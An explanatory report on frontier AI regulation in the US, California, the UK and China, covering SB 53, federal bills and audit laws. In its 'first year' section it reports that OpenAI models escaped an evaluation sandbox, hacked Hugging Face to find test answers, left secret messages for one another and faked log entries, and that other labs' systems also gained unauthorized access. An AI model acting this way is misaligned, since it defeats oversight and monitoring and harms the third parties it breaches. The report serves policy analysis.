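# Frontier AI regulation bills in the US Congress, California, the UK and China: where they stand and where they are heading

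## What is a frontier AI law, and how does each place make one?

A frontier AI law puts duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly to prevent disasters such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a system slipping out of its operators' control. Companies must usually publish a safety plan (a "frontier AI framework" in the American texts) and report serious incidents to a government office. Newer texts add checks by outsiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first such law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and later American bills use much of its vocabulary.

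### Who and what the laws cover

The American definitions start from the *foundation model*, which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), use nearly the same wording. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal bill as H.R. 9925 in July 2026.

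A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. Richer companies have heavier duties, but the two texts set different thresholds. In California, a *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The federal bill counts both revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Because both texts make revenue a condition, a laboratory that has raised billions and trained an enormous model but sells nothing would stay out of the upper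 tiers unless it had a rich affiliate.

A *deployer* is a company that uses or sells a service built on someone else's model, such as a bank that runs its help desk on a licensed chatbot. Neither text defines this word, but both define the verb *deploy* as making a frontier model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The company that "deploys" in this sense is usually the developer itself. The duties in both texts fall on frontier developers, so the bank has none under either.

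*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of these ways:

- It helped someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. (The federal bill adds cyber weapons, and asks only that the help was not publicly available, where California asks for "expert-level assistance".)
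- It acted without meaningful human oversight, and the act was a cyberattack or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft had a person done it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Both texts exclude harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, and the federal bill does not count a fall in share prices as damage to property. The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition further. Ten thousand separate frauds totaling $1 billion would probably fall outside it, as would biased hiring or lost jobs. The July bill includes the phrase, but a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 did not, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out in a comparison with state laws.

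A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report. California counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) or a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. The federal bill counts either event even if nobody was hurt. Both texts also cover actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

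All of this concerns how models are built. A much larger body of law concerns how they are used, including rules on chatbots for children, automated hiring and deepfakes. The two categories overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public is plainly about use, but starts to look like a law on development if it requires a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release. Many state laws put obligations on both developers and deployers. The classification matters because Congress may override state laws in one category and leave those in the other alone.

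### The 10^26 line

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced the number 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) into American policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains in state law.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the model and *tokens* are the chunks of text, roughly word-sized, on which it trains. The six comes from the way training works. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more.

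For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, and the estimate counts only the parameters in that part, called active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24, about an eleventh of the threshold. A model of that size would need about 330 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, a model would need about 830 billion parameters to reach it.

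Both American texts count the computing used in the first training run plus any that the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial changes. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run would therefore become a frontier model after another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

The rules are less clear for a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The model exceeds the computing threshold because the original training run counts. But AGORA's copy of SB 53 limits "frontier developer" to a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so California's law doesn't seem to cover the small company. The federal definition is looser on this point and could use a clarifying sentence.

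Both texts provide for the threshold to change. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise but not lower it by regulation, and would have to review it at least every two years. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Under the present definition, outsiders can only guess whether a model qualifies if the company publishes neither its parameter count nor its token count. Some bills set thresholds without counting operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud computing prices and that also pass a revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

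### From proposal to law

In **Congress** a proposal often begins as a discussion draft, which members publish to collect reactions and which has no legal standing. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was one of these. The next step is introduction, when a member files the text and the House refers it to committee. H.R. 9925 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July 2026, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. (LegiScan, a bill tracker, also gives the bill "25% progression". That figure marks the stage the bill has reached and is no estimate of its chances.)

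A committee can hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far, and those that do may wait indefinitely for a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House and the Senate must pass identical text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

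Bills also lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the Kill Switch Act, wants it passed in the "lame duck" weeks before that date. Bills that miss the deadline will have to be reintroduced with a new number, in a House and Senate with Democratic majorities (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan has already published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, dated 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no bill text, which a committee would need before it could vote.

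**California** has a shorter route. The Assembly and the Senate pass a bill, and the governor signs or vetoes it. SB 53 was proposed on 7 January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it less than nine months later, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. But the veto is a serious obstacle. Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. He also signed some of the other AI bills that passed the legislature alongside SB 53 and vetoed others, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

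In the **UK**, the government controls most of Parliament's time, so its plans matter most. It sets them out in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of each session. Being in the speech does not make a bill law, as the British Institute of Human Rights' *How are laws made?* explains, but a bill's absence is a good indication of the government's priorities. According to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026), the speech of 13 May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill.

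In the UK, ministers introduce government bills, but any member of Parliament can introduce a bill. The official guide *Legislative process* calls bills outside agreed government policy private members' bills. They go through the same stages as government bills: a formal first reading, a debate on principle at second reading, committee, report and third reading, then the same again in the other House, then Royal Assent (UK Parliament, *Stages for PMBs*). They are much less likely to become law, and many get no further than second reading (UK Parliament, *Making Laws*). A backbencher's AI bill is therefore better evidence of concern in Parliament than of coming law. Unfinished bills fall at the end of a session unless Parliament carries them over, as it did with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached report stage in the Commons when the last session closed (techUK, *The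 King's Speech*).

**China** has a hierarchy of legal instruments, and each level must conform to those above it. At the top are laws, which the National People's Congress or, far more often, its Standing Committee passes, typically after three readings. Next come the administrative regulations of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Below those are departmental rules, often titled "measures", which a ministry or a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can issue without a vote in the legislature. The central rules on generative AI are at this level, issued by the CAC and six other bodies as interim measures in July 2023. Measures are quick to write and revise, but they can set only light penalties themselves and must refer to a law for heavier ones. National standards sit outside this hierarchy, and although some are mandatory, most are recommendations.

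### What binds a developer

| Place | Binds private developers once in force | Does not bind them by itself |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Acts of Congress; agency regulations made under an Act | Executive orders; White House accords; policy statements; discussion drafts |
| California | Statutes; regulations made under them | Reports and recommendations from state departments |
| UK | Acts of Parliament; regulations that ministers make under an Act | The King's Speech; select committee reports; requests from ministers or the AI Security Institute |
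| China | Laws; State Council regulations; departmental measures; mandatory standards | Recommended standards; ethical guidelines; policy plans |

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, and it can bind companies only where a statute already gives the president or an agency power over them. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, for instance, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It did not repeal any of those laws. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in 2026, has even less legal force. *United States*, Tam's survey of the new American rules, lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

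The government bodies that test frontier models have the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives a newer name for it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, but this would be an agreement between governments, and each would still need domestic law to hold a company to it.

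However, voluntary documents can become binding when a law refers to them. The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before anyone required it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes a company's own promises enforceable. The law also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an acceptable substitute for the state's own procedure. A developer that chooses the federal guidance and then fails to follow it violates California law. Something similar happens in China when officials use a recommended standard to judge whether a company may launch its service. A company that wants to launch then has little choice but to follow the standard, even though it is formally optional.

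Congress had passed no comprehensive AI legislation by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months at the start of December 2026. In the UK, 10 Downing Street promised to pass the cyber security bill in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (1 December 2026), which did not mention a frontier AI bill. In early December 2026, China had binding measures for public generative AI services but no general AI law.

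## What does California already require of frontier developers?

California requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model and report the most serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety plan that it writes itself. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, had wanted it to require more.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

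Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set the auditing standards.

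Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also feared that the bill would hold back useful innovation. Eight Californian members of Congress had written to him that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical". His point about size is fair, but SB 53, which he signed, also has a computing threshold, so he evidently could accept a size test when it came with lighter duties.

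The veto message, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Under the report's motto, "trust but verify", the state should let companies choose their safety practices, because they know most about their own models, but make them disclose what they do and check their claims. For the near term, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

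SB 53 put those recommendations into a bill, but amendments weakened it before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, lists the changes. The amendments removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm, which mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

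### The framework and the reports

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places its heaviest duty on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes their approach to ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
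- reducing the risks that the tests reveal
- reviewing tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out
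- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches outside assessment, but the law doesn't require it to hire an assessor. No state office approves the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a change can take effect before the public hears of it.

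Frontier developers of every size must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day they deploy it. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all of this in the system card or model card, the technical document they commonly publish with a release. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

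Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it informs OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

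SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What counts as an incident

The definition of a critical safety incident decides how much the state learns. The California Legislature wrote four categories:

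- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- deception by a model of its own developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

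A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of model weights to California unless somebody is hurt, even if the weights belong to the world's most capable model. The second category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds for casualties and damage. Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred. Under the enacted definition, a major cyberattack is reportable only if it fits one of these four categories, although a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office lists major cyberattacks among the reportable incidents.

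Every frontier developer, large or small, must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

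Federal rules can replace this part of the law. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares to OES that it will follow the designated federal rules satisfies California's incident rules to the extent that it satisfies the federal ones. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer meets these conditions.

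The clause covers only incident reporting. A developer that reported incidents to the federal government would still have to produce the framework, transparency reports and summaries on internal use that California requires. The designated rules don't have to require reports to the state, so California could learn less about incidents than it does now.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

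If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also award attorney's fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

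*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, argues that these protections are illusory because late amendments restricted who qualifies and what they can report. The complaint about who qualifies is right, since the protections don't cover contractors or an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem. However, an older California whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53. The limits on what can be reported look less severe, because a covered employee can report that the company has broken its own framework without predicting a disaster.

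Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer faces them if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

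### Two developers on either side of the line

Suppose two independent companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Last calendar year, one had revenue of $450 million and the other had $600 million.

| Matter | $450 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly |
| Transparency report for a new model | Seven basic items | The same items, plus summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps |
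| Risk from internal use | No summary | Summary to OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same |
| Public statements | Nothing misleading about catastrophic risk | Same, and nothing misleading about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
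| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose both companies discover on 3 March that intruders have stolen a frontier model's weights and that the theft has injured someone. Each must report it to OES by 18 March. If neither does, the attorney general can seek a penalty only from the company with $600 million in annual revenue, and the maximum for one violation would be about 0.17 percent of that revenue. If the theft had injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, neither company would have had to report it.

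A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates. If a parent company with $100 million of its own revenue had controlled the smaller company last year, the combined $550 million would make the smaller company a large developer.

### The first year

From 1 January 2026 a large developer that broke its own framework was also breaking the law. An accusation followed within six weeks.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards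 to keep such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity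 before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

Under the statute, good faith can excuse a misleading statement about compliance but not an actual failure to follow the framework. To show such a failure, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework OpenAI wrote required. Vague promises are harder to prove broken, which gives every developer a reason to keep its framework vague. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

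A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers and placed them in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

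At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This seems right for three of the four categories. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but those categories also require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any.

It is less clear whether the incident falls under the deception category. METR, an AI research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. That looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reported that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic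 risk" is harder to meet, and the statute doesn't define the phrase. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified, but a spokesperson for his office still defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and those incidents did not trigger the law either. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was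 then in its last days.

At the start of the year, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program and investigating sexualized images produced by the chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By early September he had also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he said he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed the state's consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. That list does not include SB 53. Bonta can also hold OpenAI to a binding agreement from its 2025 restructuring that includes security commitments. California may therefore pursue the best-known AI accident of 2026 under laws that are not specific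 to frontier models.

From 1 January 2027, OES must issue annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then the public has little information, because the individual reports are confidential. Even the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

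### Too heavy or too light?

Business groups thought the bill was too demanding. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already added a revenue threshold to spare smaller startups, and legislators later raised that threshold fivefold.

After a year, the complaint about cost looks weak. A smaller developer has to publish a short list of facts, which can go in its model card. The large companies were already writing frameworks, and Wiener stressed in his press release that SB 53 created no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Anthropic backed the bill before it passed, and OpenAI, which withheld its support until Newsom had signed it, now wants the law to cover more. Duplication is the more serious worry. The Future of Privacy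 Forum noted that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and a developer that operates in all three states must keep track of each set of rules.

The opposite criticism, that SB 53 is too weak, has held up better. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that companies write their own standards and the law has no systematic way to check that they meet them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its own framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.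 According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that strict rules would be premature while so little is known. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a first step that uses structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, similarly argues that better information eases the dilemma between regulating too early, which may entrench bad policy, and too late, which leaves people exposed. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

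This is a good defense of starting with transparency, but the law's definition of an incident failed to meet that standard in 2026. Regulators needed evidence like the details of the Hugging Face breach, and the law did not entitle them to it. The public learned those details from OpenAI and from investigators who worked on the company's terms. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed to cover only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The Carnegie paper also calls for California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

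Wiener believes that the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, and Calvin argues that it would have put the state on a path to mandatory audits. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. An annual audit would have given someone outside OpenAI the right to examine how the company tested dangerous models, which SB 53 does not, though the audit might easily have missed an unknown flaw in an internal software service. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

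## How have California and other states moved towards outside audits?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but it does not require an independent check that they do. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that lets the state certify expert auditors and another that requires AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois will require large developers to hire one from 2028, and California's next governor says he wants independent verification in the law too.

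### SB 813 and the certified auditors

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a class of certified auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and why they would lose the designation, such as for a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

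Audits under SB 813 are voluntary. Its last section states that nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, and McNerney's press release also calls the framework voluntary. The CBS News headline on the signing, which referred to laws "requiring independent audits", is wrong about SB 813.

Even when a developer volunteers, the state may learn little about the developer. SB 813 requires each IVO to report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own standards, methods, governance and funding, and on any changes to its application. The bill doesn't require the IVO to share what it found inside the companies.

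In the spring of 2025, SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The signed law contains no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

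Suppose a developer hires an IVO and passes its audit, and a year later the developer's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Under the 2025 version, certification would have protected the developer from the hospital's lawsuit. Under the signed law, the case goes ahead and the court can weigh the audit along with everything else. Mondaq's law-firm guide, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, says the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording doesn't limit the audit's use to the defense, however, so the hospital's lawyers could cite it if it had found faults that the developer then ignored.

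The bill also lost its proposed commission. The January 2026 version would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, as the bill's source. A later version gave the commission two sets of standards to write, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained: a minimum set for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that went well beyond it. The signed law leaves the work to an existing agency instead. By then few legislators opposed the bill. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records, and the Senate agreed to the final version 37 to 0.

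### AB 1405 and the register

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors pay an annual fee and must not audit a company if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Violators risk removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. Mondaq adds that auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

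An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed law has a weaker rule, which bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company right after finishing.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so someone who checks whether they do would presumably have to register. Registration might not be required for someone who only tests whether a model can help make a weapon, since no California law limits that ability.

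The laws gave the state until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for IVOs and until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing them, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the dates forward. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

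California requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits under SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after SB 813, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state does not require outside audits of companies that train models able to break into other firms' computers.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to SB 53 but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to register with the state. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is three times California's maximum per violation.

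Illinois made the bigger change by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The leading laboratories sell their models nationwide, so most of them will probably need an auditor whatever California decides. The same audit may also count in California, because SB 813 directs the state's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar rules if they also meet California's requirements.

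Utah's HB 286 failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it. Such opposition has much more influence on lawmakers in a Republican-run state than in California.

### Would the audits be any good?

Bauer-Kahan made the case for audits when Newsom signed her bill, saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier draft. On this view, the public shouldn't have to take a company's word for safety, just as investors don't take its word for profits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, wants audits for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

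The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed the draft. Its witness called the bill "premature", saying that AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors' competence. She warned that a register without standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The signed laws partly address these concerns by allowing two more years before registration becomes compulsory and requiring the state to set criteria for IVOs. But financial audits rely on accounting rules that took decades to develop, and AI has no equivalent yet.

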